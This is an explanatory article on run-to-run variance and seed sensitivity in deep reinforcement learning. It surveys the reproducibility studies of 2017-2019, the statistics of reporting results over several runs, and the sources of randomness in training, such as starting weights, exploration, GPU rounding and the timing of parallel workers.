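# Run-to-run variance and seed sensitivity in deep reinforcement learning

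## Training runs, random seeds and three kinds of variation

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network to choose the actions. Researchers have applied it to video games, robots and, more recently, language models. Chance plays a large part in how training turns out. Training the same agent twice, with the same code and settings, can produce one agent that has mastered the task and another that has learned almost nothing. Run-to-run variance is this spread of results across repeated training runs.

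This variation can be large. In *RLDISCOVER*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) used a standard algorithm to train a simulated robot arm to insert a peg into a hole. They ran the training three times, for one million time steps each, changing only the seed, the number that starts the program's random-number generators. They then tested each trained arm on 20 attempts. The three arms averaged 3,424.7, 25.7 and 5.3 points per attempt. The mean of these scores, 1,151.9, is far from all three.

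### The learning loop

What the agent learns is a policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, and learning means changing the network's weights. A training run is one complete execution of the learning algorithm, from the starting weights to the final policy. It consists of a short cycle, repeated many times:

1. The policy acts. At each time step the network takes in the state of the environment (for a walking robot, the positions and speeds of its joints) and puts out an action, such as the torque at each joint. In many algorithms the network puts out probabilities and the program draws the action from them, so that the agent also tries things it does not yet favour.
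2. The environment returns a new state and a reward. This continues until the episode ends, for instance because the robot fell over or the time ran out. The total reward over one episode is the return.
3. The program uses the recorded states, actions and rewards to update the network's weights.
4. The updated policy gathers the next data.

The algorithm looks for weights that make the expected return high. Duan, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control*, write the quantity to maximise as the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive time steps. The discount factor γ is usually slightly below 1, so later rewards count a little less. Published scores are normally the undiscounted sum of the rewards.

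Algorithms differ mostly in the update. A common recipe starts by estimating an advantage for each action taken, which is how much better the action turned out than the agent could have expected in that state. The program then shifts the weights θ in the direction given by the average of

∇θ log πθ(a|s) · Â

where πθ(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s, and Â is the estimated advantage. An action with a positive advantage becomes more probable, and one with a negative advantage less so.

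Ordinary supervised learning lacks the fourth step of the loop. A program that learns to label photographs works through a fixed dataset with the right answers attached, as Irpan (2018), then a researcher at Google Brain, pointed out in a blog post on the difficulties of the field. A reinforcement-learning agent produces its own data. If an early update makes a robot lean forward a little more, the next batch of experience comes from a robot that leans forward, and the next update is based only on that batch.

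The advantage calls for a number that says what the agent could have expected. The value function supplies it. This is an estimate, usually from a second neural network, of how much reward is still to come from a given state. The network needs a target to learn from, and the obvious choice is to wait for the end of the episode and see how much reward did come. Most algorithms take a shortcut. They use the reward of the next step or few steps and add the network's own estimate for the state that follows:

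target = r + γ · V(s′)

Suppose the network estimates the value of the current state as 50, the agent receives a reward of 1, and the network estimates the value of the next state as 60. With γ = 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 60 = 60.4, and the update moves the first estimate part of the way from 50 to 60.4. This target is called bootstrapped because it uses the same network's estimate for the next state.

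The shortcut lets the agent learn at every step, without waiting for episodes to finish. But the 60 in the example is a guess, and if it is too high, the error carries over into the value of the earlier state. The target also changes whenever the network's weights change. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats bootstrapping with a changing network as the central difficulty of DQN, one of the earliest successful deep reinforcement learning algorithms. A common remedy, which Duan and colleagues also used, is to compute the target from a separate copy of the network that changes more slowly.

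### Algorithms and benchmarks

The studies of run-to-run variance return again and again to a handful of algorithms, which fall into three families.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly by the recipe above, using data just gathered with the current policy. TRPO (trust region policy optimization) adds a limit on how far one update may move the policy. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO (proximal policy optimization) as a simpler alternative. PPO removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction, typically 20%. ACKTR also aims to limit how far each update moves the policy, but uses an approximation that requires less computation than TRPO's.

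DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) and SAC (soft actor-critic) are actor-critic methods, which train a policy (the actor) alongside a value network (the critic). Both draw their training examples from stored experience that earlier versions of the policy collected. SAC, which was used to train the peg-inserting arm, also rewards the policy for keeping its actions somewhat random.

Value-based methods choose actions from learned values, without a separate policy network. DQN (deep Q-network) learns a value for each action available in a given state and picks the action with the highest value. This works when the actions are few and distinct, like the buttons on a game controller. Rainbow combines DQN with several later improvements.

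The boundaries are loose, since PPO also trains a value function and Li and colleagues therefore class it as an actor-critic method. For run-to-run variance, it is more useful to distinguish algorithms that learn only from fresh data from those that store past data and reuse it.

Three sets of tasks serve as the usual benchmarks. The MuJoCo tasks, named after the physics simulator they run in, use simulated bodies such as Hopper, HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid, most of which earn reward for moving forward. The scale of returns differs between tasks. *ProDVI* (2026), a paper on initialising value networks, gives reference scores for one strong version of SAC of 14,824 on HalfCheetah and 2,926 on Hopper, so a gap of 500 points matters much more on Hopper than on HalfCheetah.

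The DeepMind Control Suite uses the same simulator, but every episode lasts at most 1,000 steps and returns always lie between 0 and 1,000, which makes the spread between runs easy to interpret. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) found that identically configured PPO runs had returns from about 200 to about 900 on the suite's walker-stand task, where a two-legged body has to stand up and stay up.

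The Atari benchmark is a collection of old video games, which the agent usually plays from the screen image alone. Scores differ widely from game to game, so researchers often express them relative to a human player's score.

### What a seed fixes

A computer produces "random" numbers with a deterministic formula that starts from a number called the random seed, so the same seed always yields the same sequence. A training run uses these numbers throughout, for example to set the network's starting weights and to choose which actions to try. Setting the seed takes a few lines of code, one for each generator in use. *ProDVI* seeded the generators of Python and two of its libraries, NumPy and PyTorch, using five seeds for each method and task: 42, 99, 123, 520 and 668.

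Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026) tested the effect of the seed in *GzDRL*, a framework for training robots in the simulator Gazebo. They first trained a simulated drone to hover with PPO in five separate runs with the same seed. All five ended with a return of 18.43, and every saved copy of the network matched its counterparts in the other runs exactly. Five more runs, each with a different seed, averaged 18.08 with a standard deviation of 1.27, and no two had matching networks at any point. All ten runs had the same configuration, meaning everything the experimenter fixes before a run (algorithm, code, task, training length and hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate or the size of the network). The seed of the simulated environment also stayed fixed, so the whole spread came from random draws on the learning side.

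Exact repetition of this kind needs software that has no other source of randomness, and the framework's designers had built it for that purpose. They found that with the more usual way of connecting Gazebo to a learning program, message delays varied and identical starting points led to measurably different trajectories.

Whether a seed gives good results depends on the task. In the results of Li and colleagues, seed 123 gave SAC its best score on peg insertion and on Hopper, but its worst on opening a door. The number is only a label for one set of random draws, and the same draws can have different effects on different tasks. An algorithm's "seed sensitivity" means that its results depend heavily on those draws.

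### Episodes, checkpoints and runs

Returns also vary for other reasons, and the different kinds of variation are easy to confuse. Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019) distinguish three kinds in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*.

A trained policy's return varies between episodes. Its weights are fixed, but a robot may start from a slightly different position, a game may produce different events, or the policy may sample its actions at random. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) studied this variation in agents trained on Atari games and argued that researchers should report a trained agent's performance as a distribution, because a single figure omits too much.

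Variation within a run appears between checkpoints, the copies of the network saved at intervals during training. An agent may do well at 600,000 steps, badly at 700,000 and well again at 800,000. Chan and colleagues measure these drops by comparing the score at each point with the highest score the run had reached before. They note that users of an unstable algorithm have to save and test checkpoints more often to find one that performs well.

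Run-to-run variance is the variation between separate training runs of the same configuration, each of which starts from scratch and produces its own policy. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares the agents produced by one algorithm to animals of one species, in that the agents differ by nature (their initial weights) and by nurture (their chance experiences in the environment).

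Each kind of variation calls for a different remedy. Testing a policy on more episodes gives a more precise estimate of how good it is. Averaging over several late checkpoints reduces the effect of a dip at the end of training. Finding out what a second run would have produced requires running the training again. A run's published score always includes a little variation between episodes and between checkpoints, because it comes from a limited number of episodes at particular moments. This hardly matters in the peg-insertion case, because two equally good policies would have almost no chance of averaging 5.3 and 3,424.7 over 20 episodes each.

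Papers also differ in what they count as the result of a run. Li and colleagues test the finished policy. Schulman and colleagues, in their comparison on simulated robots, average over the last 100 episodes of training. Tanaka and Mahmood, like Duan and colleagues before them, average over all episodes, which gives credit for learning quickly. The same set of runs can show a somewhat different spread under each convention.

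### Standard deviation and standard error

Two statistics turn up wherever researchers report results over several runs. A real example with five runs shows how they differ. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) lists the success rates of agents that learned to reach given goals in a small environment. Environment, network, update rule and episode length were the same for all of them. These are the runs with seeds 14 to 18:

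| Seed | Success rate | Difference from the mean | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.46 | −0.024 | 0.0006 |
| 15 | 0.30 | −0.184 | 0.0339 |
| 16 | 0.67 | +0.186 | 0.0346 |
| 17 | 0.40 | −0.084 | 0.0071 |
| 18 | 0.59 | +0.106 | 0.0112 |

The mean is 0.484. The standard deviation measures how far the individual runs typically lie from it. The squared differences from the mean add up to 0.087. Dividing this by one less than the number of runs gives 0.087 / 4 = 0.0218, and the square root of that is the standard deviation, 0.148. The standard error measures how uncertain the mean is. It is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, which is 0.148 / √5 = 0.066.

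Going by the standard error, the mean success rate of five newly trained agents would typically fall about 0.07 from the algorithm's true mean. For someone who trains a single agent, the relevant measure is the standard deviation, which is about twice as large. Across all the seeds in that experiment, success rates ranged from about 0.26 to 0.67.

More runs generally reduce the standard error but not the standard deviation. If the experimenter trained 20 agents and their results varied as much as those of these five, the standard deviation would stay near 0.148 while the standard error fell to 0.033. With 500 agents the standard error would be below 0.007, but a single agent would be no more predictable than before. For this reason, Tanaka and Mahmood object to using standard errors as a measure of spread.

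People outside machine learning have long confused standard deviation with standard error. In medicine, the tutorial *Common statistical errors in systematic reviews* lists this among the most common mistakes in entering data. *Biostatistics as a Tool for Medical Research* cites a clinical study that gave its patients' mean age as 42.6 years with a standard error of 2 years, which didn't tell readers how widely the patients' ages varied. A figure such as "18.1 ± 1.3" is therefore incomplete unless its author says what the 1.3 measures.

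When there are few runs, the standard deviation depends noticeably on which formula is used. Some authors divide the sum of squared deviations by the number of runs instead of one less. Li and colleagues do this for their three peg-insertion runs and get 1,607, while the formula used above would give 1,968.

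## The reproducibility critiques of 2017 to 2019

Researchers in deep reinforcement learning usually judge a new algorithm by running it and an established algorithm a few times each on the standard tasks and reporting which has the higher average score. With three or five runs per algorithm, these averages can have large standard errors. Between 2017 and 2019, several groups examined how reliable such comparisons were.

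### Averages of five runs that disagree

TRPO and DDPG were common baselines for new algorithms on the MuJoCo tasks, but their published scores differed widely. Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2017) collected some of these scores in *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*. Duan and colleagues had reported an average return of 1,914 for TRPO on HalfCheetah. Islam and colleagues got 3,576 with their own tuned settings and the same number of training iterations.

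Papers used different hyperparameters, which could explain part of such gaps. To see how much chance alone could contribute, Islam and colleagues trained each algorithm ten times on HalfCheetah and ten times on Hopper, using the best settings they had found and changing only the seed. They then randomly split each set of ten runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. For TRPO, the two average learning curves were far apart on HalfCheetah. They also differed on Hopper, but the difference was not statistically significant. DDPG remained unstable on both tasks even after tuning.

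They also noticed that several public codebases contained routines that search for the best random seed. One was in rllab, the library that Duan and colleagues had built for their benchmark. A seed search makes an algorithm look better without improving it. A researcher who searches seeds for a new method but not for the old one will tend to find that the new one performs better, even if the two are equally good.

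Islam and colleagues asked researchers to average results over more than five runs, state the number of runs, and report means and standard deviations instead of maximum returns.

### The seed-split experiment

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017), a longer paper by an overlapping group, followed in the same year. It examined several obstacles to reproducing results, including network size and differences between public implementations of the same algorithm. To test the effect of random seeds, the group trained TRPO on HalfCheetah ten times with identical hyperparameters but different seeds, split the runs into two sets of five, and plotted the average learning curve of each set. The curves were very different, and a two-sample t-test gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016.

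The t statistic is the difference between two group means, divided by the standard error of that difference. For two groups of five runs with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ it is

t = (mean₁ − mean₂) / √(s₁²/5 + s₂²/5)

The p-value is the probability of a t-statistic at least this far from zero if both groups come from the same distribution. By convention, a result with p below 0.05 counts as significant. Here the significant difference was a false positive, because both groups used the same algorithm, task and hyperparameters. A researcher who labeled one group "TRPO" and the other "improved TRPO" could have published the difference as an improvement.

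One split can't establish how often a random split produces a significant difference. Ten runs can form two groups of five in 126 different ways, and a test at the 5% level, if its assumptions hold, flags about 5% of random splits, or about six of the 126. The rate would be the same with groups of fifty, because extra runs bring the two averages closer together but make the test more sensitive at the same pace. Islam and colleagues wondered in a footnote how many runs it would take for any two averages to always look alike, but no finite number guarantees that.

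The gap between the averages is a separate matter from its significance, and large gaps can be common. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that five of ten runs end at a return of about 4,000 and the other five at about 2,000. The possible splits are then:

| Good runs in each group | Number of splits | Gap between the averages |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 0 | 1 | 2,000 |
| 4 and 1 | 25 | 1,200 |
| 3 and 2 | 100 | 400 |

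In 26 of the 126 splits, about a fifth, the averages differ by at least 1,200 points. Only the first of these splits is significant under a t-test (for the 25 in the second row, p is about 0.07). A reader who compares only the averages would be misled far more often than one who runs the test.

Irpan, summarizing the experiment, wrote that such a result takes "careful selection". But Islam and colleagues write that they "randomly average two groups of 5", and Henderson and colleagues state in their supplement that they divided the runs at random. For any given ten runs, even the most lopsided split has a 1 in 126 chance of being drawn, so the outcome was unlucky but not extraordinary. It also had more than one chance to appear, because the researchers drew splits for two algorithms on two tasks. The main text of the longer paper shows the most striking one.

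The two papers report the same t and p values for HalfCheetah, and Islam and Henderson jointly led both. The figures therefore almost certainly come from one experiment and count as one piece of evidence, although the first paper describes the settings as "best tuned" and the second as default.

According to Henderson and colleagues, the t-statistic and p-value come from an "average 2-sample t-test across entire training distribution". They probably ran a test at each point along the learning curves and averaged the results, since a single test on five runs against five with t = −9.09 would give a p-value of about 0.00002, eighty times smaller than the one in the paper. Neither paper's description of the test mentions a correction for correlated time steps. A run that is ahead at one point in training is usually still ahead a little later, so the many tests mostly repeat the same evidence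 from only ten runs. The exact p-value is therefore not very informative. The plot is more persuasive because it shows two genuine five-run averages of one algorithm that look like results from different algorithms.

### Wide intervals and selected runs

Henderson and colleagues also estimated how uncertain ordinary five-run averages were, using the bootstrap. The program draws five scores at random from the five runs, allowing repeats, and takes their mean. It repeats this 10,000 times, and the spread of the resulting means yields a 95% confidence interval, a range built to contain the true mean in 95% of repeated experiments. Their means and intervals for two tasks were:

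| Algorithm | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 5,037 (3,664 to 6,574) | 1,632 (607 to 2,370) |
| ACKTR | 3,888 (2,288 to 5,131) | 2,546 (1,875 to 3,217) |
| PPO | 3,043 (1,920 to 4,165) | 2,715 (2,589 to 2,847) |
| TRPO | 1,254.5 (999 to 1,464) | 2,965 (2,854 to 3,076) |

The interval for DDPG on HalfCheetah is 2,910 points wide, more than half of the mean, while the interval for TRPO on Hopper is only 222 points wide. Both come from five runs, so five may be plenty for one combination of algorithm and task and far too few for another. The order of the algorithms also reverses between the tasks, with DDPG first on HalfCheetah and last on Hopper.

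On HalfCheetah, DDPG averaged 1,149 points more than ACKTR, but the difference was not statistically significant in a t-test on five runs of each (p = 0.10). DDPG's lead over PPO was larger and was significant (p = 0.029), even though the two confidence intervals overlapped. Overlapping intervals therefore do not prove that a difference is due to chance.

With only five runs, the bootstrap can miss failures because it only resamples the observed scores. If one run in ten fails but none of the five did, the interval won't reflect the risk of failure. Henderson and colleagues acknowledged that resampling from too small a sample gives no firm answer. Instead of recommending a fixed number of runs, they suggested power analysis, which estimates how many runs a comparison needs.

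Their survey of practice covered seven papers. Three had used five runs per result, one had used three, and the paper that introduced PPO had used between three and nine. The other two had reported only their best runs. One reported the top five, and the paper that introduced ACKTR reported the top two or three. Seven papers from one area of the field are not a representative sample, but Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, list fifteen papers that used fewer than ten seeds and describe this as common practice.

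Reporting only the best runs distorts results more than using a small number of runs. The five agents tabulated in the previous section had a mean success rate of 0.484, but the top three averaged 0.573 and the top two 0.63. A researcher who reported the top two for a "new" algorithm and all five for the "old" one would report a 30% improvement, even though both scores came from the same five runs. Small samples produce errors in either direction, which further runs can correct, but selecting the top runs always raises the score, and the best two tend to score higher when there are more runs to choose from.

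### Failed runs and a hundred seeds

An average can also hide failed runs, which end near the score of an untrained policy while other runs of the same configuration succeed. Irpan centred his discussion of seeds on them in his blog post *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*. His example was Pendulum, one of the easiest control tasks. The agent applies a turning force to balance a single pendulum upright, and the reward rises steadily as the pendulum approaches the vertical. After fixing every bug in his program, he ran it ten times with different seeds, and three of the runs failed.

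"A 30% failure rate counts as working," he wrote. He found a similar rate in a published plot of TRPO with an added exploration method on a harder version of HalfCheetah. The 25th percentile score across ten runs was close to zero, so about a quarter of the runs had failed. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a failure rate, though. With three failures in ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 7% to 65%.

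Irpan wrote that if a supervised-learning program did no better than chance in 30% of attempts, he would be confident that it had a bug. When a reinforcement-learning program failed that often, he couldn't tell whether the cause was a bug, bad hyperparameters or an unlucky seed. Reimplementing one published algorithm took him six weeks instead of the two or three he had expected, and he blamed the delay on software bugs that were hard to detect under these conditions. He saw sensitivity to seeds as a warning sign, because if chance alone changes the results this much, a real difference in the code could change them even more.

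More runs would separate luck from error, but they cost computing time, and testing several settings multiplies the cost again. Mania and colleagues got around this with a much cheaper algorithm, which they called augmented random search. Its policy is linear: each component of the action is a weighted sum of the measurements that describe the robot's state. There is no neural network. The algorithm starts with all weights at zero and repeats three operations. It draws N random directions δ in the space of weights. For each direction it tries out the policy with the weights shifted a little one way and a little the other way, and records the returns r₊ and r₋. Then it moves the weights θ towards the better side:

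θ ← θ + (α/N) · Σ (r₊ − r₋) · δ

where α sets the size of the step. The full version adds refinements, such as dividing the step by the standard deviation of the returns.

Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) first tested their random search method on three seeds, as was common, and it equalled or beat the published results of neural-network methods on most of the MuJoCo tasks. Training was fast enough that they could then run it with 100 new seeds on each of six tasks. Half of the runs on Humanoid, often considered the hardest of these tasks, reached the target within 21 minutes on a single machine with 48 processors. The method succeeded about 70% of the time on five of the tasks, but 20% of the time on Walker2d.

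Some of the unsuccessful runs would have reached a high return with more training, while others had settled on an inferior solution. On Humanoid, slower seeds led to hopping on one leg, walking backwards or moving in a swirl.

With success rates like these, results from three seeds can be misleading. If each run has a 70% chance of success, all three succeed in 0.7³ = 34% of cases, so about one paper in three would report a method that never failed. If the chance is 20%, all three runs fail about half of the time, and the method looks useless.

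Random search uses no neural network or bootstrapped value function, and it starts every run with its weights at zero, yet its outcomes still varied greatly. Large variance can therefore arise on these tasks without deep networks, though they may add to it.

The same experiment showed that hyperparameters tuned on a few seeds can fail on others. Mania and colleagues had chosen the hyperparameters for each task by their results on the three original seeds. On Walker2d, the chosen setting reached the target return after an average of 24,000 episodes on those seeds, but succeeded in only a fifth of the runs on new ones. They explained how this can happen with a thought experiment in which an optimisation method takes random steps towards the lowest point of a curve, and the researcher fixes the seed so that the first random draw is always the same. By trying enough step sizes, the researcher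 will eventually find one that lands on the lowest point in a single step. This doesn't show that the method generally needs only one step, because the step size suits only that draw. To avoid this problem, they recommended tuning on one set of problems and evaluating on another, with many seeds.

The 30% failure rate for linear random search can't be used to estimate the rate for PPO or SAC, because they learn differently. At the time, running those methods a hundred times on every task took more compute than anyone could easily get.

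### Atari: one run, then five

The computation required was an even greater obstacle on the Atari games. The usual training length of 200 million frames is about 38 days of play at normal speed, and the full benchmark has some 60 games. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that the scores first published for DQN came from a single run per game.

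Machado and colleagues trained DQN again on 60 games, with five runs per game. In Asterix, the mean score after 100 million frames was 3,423, with a standard deviation of 214 between runs. After 200 million frames, the mean had dropped to 2,867 and the standard deviation had grown to 1,355, so a single run could have shown either steady progress or a collapse. In Seaquest, the standard deviation at the end of training was 741, half the mean. One run would have been enough in Freeway, where the mean was 33.0 and the standard deviation was 0.3.

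With five runs per game, scores after 200 million frames were significantly better than after 100 million in only 18 of the 60 games. Machado and colleagues warned that their test might be too weak to detect real changes with so few runs. They ran another algorithm, which used hand-designed features instead of a deep network and needed less computation, 24 times per game.

Machado and colleagues mostly criticized incompatible ways of measuring a score. Many papers followed the original DQN study, which tested the agent at intervals during training and reported its best checkpoint. This hides any later collapse in performance. It also biases the score upwards, as reporting only the top two of five runs does, because it selects the highest of many noisy scores. Machado and colleagues recommended reporting the average score over the most recent training episodes at several fixed points in training.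 Papers also disagreed on whether an episode ends when the agent loses one life or when the game is over, and on whether to tune hyperparameters on the same games used for the final scores. These differences can make direct comparisons between papers misleading, however many runs each paper reports.

Atari games also had too little randomness. The emulator is deterministic, so the same sequence of actions always leads to the same result, and an agent can score well by memorising a sequence without looking at the screen. Machado and colleagues showed this with a program called the Brute, which memorised sequences in this way and averaged 6,909 points in Asterix, about twice DQN's 3,501. They then introduced "sticky actions", which give the emulator a 25% chance at each time step of repeating the previous action instead of taking the new one. The Brute's score fell to 308, while DQN's fell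 only to 3,123. The added randomness separated agents that had learned to react from those that had memorised a sequence, so removing randomness from a benchmark would be a poor way to make results repeatable.

### What the conferences changed

Conferences responded with measures for machine learning as a whole. In 2018 the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) hosted a reproducibility challenge, where participants, mostly graduate-course students, tried to reproduce the results of submitted papers. NeurIPS, the field's largest conference, followed in 2019 with a code submission policy, its own reproducibility challenge, and a reproducibility checklist that authors completed when they submitted a paper. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) describes the NeurIPS programme. Joelle Pineau had also co-authored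 the seed-split paper.

The checklist was modeled on one the journal *Nature* used for the life sciences. Its items included how authors had divided their data for training and testing, and what ranges of hyperparameters they had tried. Authors were expected to provide code only for accepted papers, and only by the deadline for the final version. Even so, about 40% of authors said they had supplied code with their first submission. When code was available, reviewers looked at it in 2,255 of 5,298 cases and found it useful in judging the paper in 1,315.

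Access to code addresses some of the critics' complaints by revealing hyperparameters and other details that a paper leaves out, but it helps less with the problem of seeds. Pineau and colleagues define reproducible work as repeating an experiment with the same data and the same tools. A repeat with the same seed can return the published score exactly, even if that seed was lucky, and only runs with new seeds can show that it was. But Pineau and colleagues also listed misused statistics and claims based on too few experiments among the causes of unreliable results, and they noted that machine-learning papers seldom included any statistical analysis.

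The figures on code submission do not show whether researchers also began to train more runs per paper. Two of the 2026 papers described in the previous section still used few runs. Li and colleagues trained three for their peg-inserting arm, and *ProDVI* used five seeds for each method and task, the same number that Duan and colleagues used in 2016.

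## Where chance enters a training run

The random seed is a single number that fixes random draws at many points in a run. In *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018) identified these draws in a DQN program to control each one separately. Their test case was Breakout, an Atari game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against rows of bricks. Other deep reinforcement-learning algorithms involve much the same draws.

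### Draws that a seed controls

Before the agent takes its first action, the program sets the neural network's weights to small random numbers. If every weight started at zero, units in the same layer would all receive the same updates and stay identical. The linear policies of Mania and colleagues don't have this problem, so they could start with every weight at zero.

Each episode then needs a starting state. A robot simulator may pick slightly different joint positions every time. An Atari game always begins the same way, so DQN programs traditionally open each episode with a random number of do-nothing actions. (In Breakout, these have no effect.)

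The agent's actions are partly random too. At each step, DQN presses a random button with probability ε and otherwise the button with the highest estimated value. In most of the Breakout runs, ε started at 1, so play was entirely random at first, and fell to 0.1 over the first million frames. PPO and SAC sample every action from the distribution that the policy network outputs. The environment may also add randomness, as Atari games do with sticky actions.

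The last source of randomness is the selection of data for each update. DQN stores its most recent experience, typically a million time steps, and picks a small batch from it at random for each update. PPO discards old experience but usually shuffles the fresh data into random batches.

A program often takes these draws from several random number generators, and a researcher who forgets to seed one of them will get different results each time. *A Survey on Reproducibility by Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) warns that a library may depend on other libraries that have their own generators. When parts of a program share a generator, one extra draw in any of them shifts all the later draws. Nagarajan and colleagues therefore gave exploration, batch selection and the do-nothing actions separate generators, so that they could vary one and hold the others fixed.

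### Rounding and the order of addition

Some randomness remains even when every random number generator has a fixed seed. Most neural networks train on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do thousands of calculations at once, and the same sum can come out slightly different each time a GPU computes it.

The cause is rounding. Computers usually store numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of significant digits, and round after each operation. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Starting from the left, 100 + 0.4 is 100.4, which rounds to 100. Adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 is 100.8, which rounds to 101:

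(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 → 100

100 + (0.4 + 0.4) → 101

Real computers keep more digits, so the discrepancies are much smaller. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an example with eight numbers whose exact total is zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders gave 102 different answers, all within 10⁻¹⁶ of zero.

A GPU divides a long sum among its many cores. If each core adds its part to the running total as soon as it finishes, the order of addition, and therefore the rounding error, can vary between runs even with the same seed. Most GPU operations avoid this by combining the parts in a fixed order. Thinking Machines repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result every time.

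The exceptions are few, but one is enough to make training unrepeatable. In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024) trained 1,000 copies of a small network that sorts scientific papers by subject. The only source of difference between the copies was one operation whose order of addition varied. After ten passes through the data, no two copies had the same weights, although all reached similar values of the loss, the error that training minimises. A deterministic version of the operation removed the differences but raised the training time from 0.18 to 0.48 seconds.

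Rounding differences begin in the last digits, but they can also affect how well a network performs. Morin and Willetts (2020), in *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, trained image classifiers repeatedly and found that test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.02 with fixed seeds and 0.027 with different seeds. They attribute nearly 74% of the standard deviation to nondeterminism. Because independent sources of variation add as variances, the share is better calculated as 0.02²/0.027², which is about 55% and still large.

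Software libraries such as PyTorch offer a deterministic mode that fixes the order of operations but runs more slowly. It may not cover every operation, and it guarantees the same result only on the same machine. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) needed results to match across machines so that outsiders could check any step of a language model's training on their own computers. Different chips add numbers in different orders, and some round once when computing a × b + c while others round twice. A CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU also produce different random sequences from the same seed. Their software uses the same order of addition, rounding rule and random-number formula on all of these chips.

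### The timing of parallel workers

Large training programs often split the work between actors, which gather experience, and a learner, which updates the network. The actors and learner run at the same time, and their relative speed affects which experience the agent learns from.

Huang, Weng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Cleanba* that timing can affect learning in IMPALA, an algorithm whose actors switch to the newest policy as soon as it arrives, even in the middle of a game. To magnify the effect, they used 80 actors recording stretches of 240 time steps. The policy changed 12 or 13 times within an average stretch. When they made the learner pause for one second after each update to simulate a slower computer, the policy changed only about once per stretch. The two versions had identical hyperparameters but clearly different learning curves over ten seeds. The demonstration covers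 one environment and exaggerates the problem on purpose, so it doesn't show how much timing matters in ordinary use.

Timing can also make runs with the same seed differ. If whichever actor is free chooses the next action, the same random number may go to one copy of the game in one run and to another copy in the next. To prevent this, Liu, Yeh and Schwing (2020), in *High-Throughput Synchronous Deep RL*, tied the random numbers to the copies of the game instead of the actors. Huang and colleagues had the learner always use data from the second-latest policy after the first few updates, so that a slow computer delays training without changing the data.

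### One source at a time

Nagarajan and colleagues built a fully deterministic version of DQN to measure how much each source of nondeterminism matters. They trained it five times on Breakout, for 20 million time steps each, and confirmed that the weights were identical throughout. They then trained five more groups of five runs, letting one source vary in each group. Every 250,000 steps they tested each network on 100 games. The agent always took the action with the highest estimated value, and every run in a group was tested on the same games, so any difference in score came from the networks.

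The table gives the final scores. The relative standard deviation is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The last column shows this ratio for each run's best checkpoint instead of its final one.

| What varied between the five runs | Mean final score | Standard deviation | Relative standard deviation | The same for best checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 146.7 | 0.0 | 0% | 0% |
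| Batches of stored experience | 132.8 | 8.9 | 6.7% | 21.5% |
| GPU operations | 126.5 | 15.7 | 12.4% | 6.2% |
| Exploratory actions | 126.9 | 21.4 | 16.9% | 11.4% |
| Sticky actions | 29.0 | 10.9 | 37.7% | 26.0% |
| Starting weights | 108.6 | 47.4 | 43.6% | 23.6% |

Most surprisingly, GPU rounding differences alone gave the final scores of these five runs a relative standard deviation of 12.4%, even though the runs had the same starting weights, seeds and deterministic game. The rounding differences didn't change any of the agent's actions for tens of thousands of steps, but from then on training enlarged them.

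The order of the sources is much less certain than the table suggests, because five runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. If scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured value. That is 28 to 136 for starting weights and 9 to 45 for GPU operations. Nagarajan and colleagues found that these two differed significantly only at the 10% level, and that starting weights and exploration did not differ significantly at all. Batch selection has the smallest spread at the end of training but one of the larger ones at the best checkpoint, where a single network that scored over 200 pulled it up. (Whether bad starting weights explain failed runs is a separate question, which this experiment didn't test.)

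The percentages are also not shares of the total spread. Once two runs differ for any reason, their agents reach different situations, and a shared exploration seed then produces the same random button press at a different point in the game. Each group's spread therefore includes the effects of everything that happens after the first difference. With sticky actions, the runs diverged almost immediately despite their shared seeds. That group also played a harder version of the game, which explains its low scores and makes it hard to compare with the others.

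In their drone experiment with PPO, Haridevan and colleagues varied the learning seed as a whole and trained for 500,000 time steps per run. They checked that runs with the same seed had produced identical networks by comparing hashes, which are short codes computed from all the weights and almost certainly differ if any weight does. The hashes matched even though each run was a separate process with eight simulated environments in parallel. Across the five runs with different seeds, the final returns had a relative standard deviation of 7.05%.

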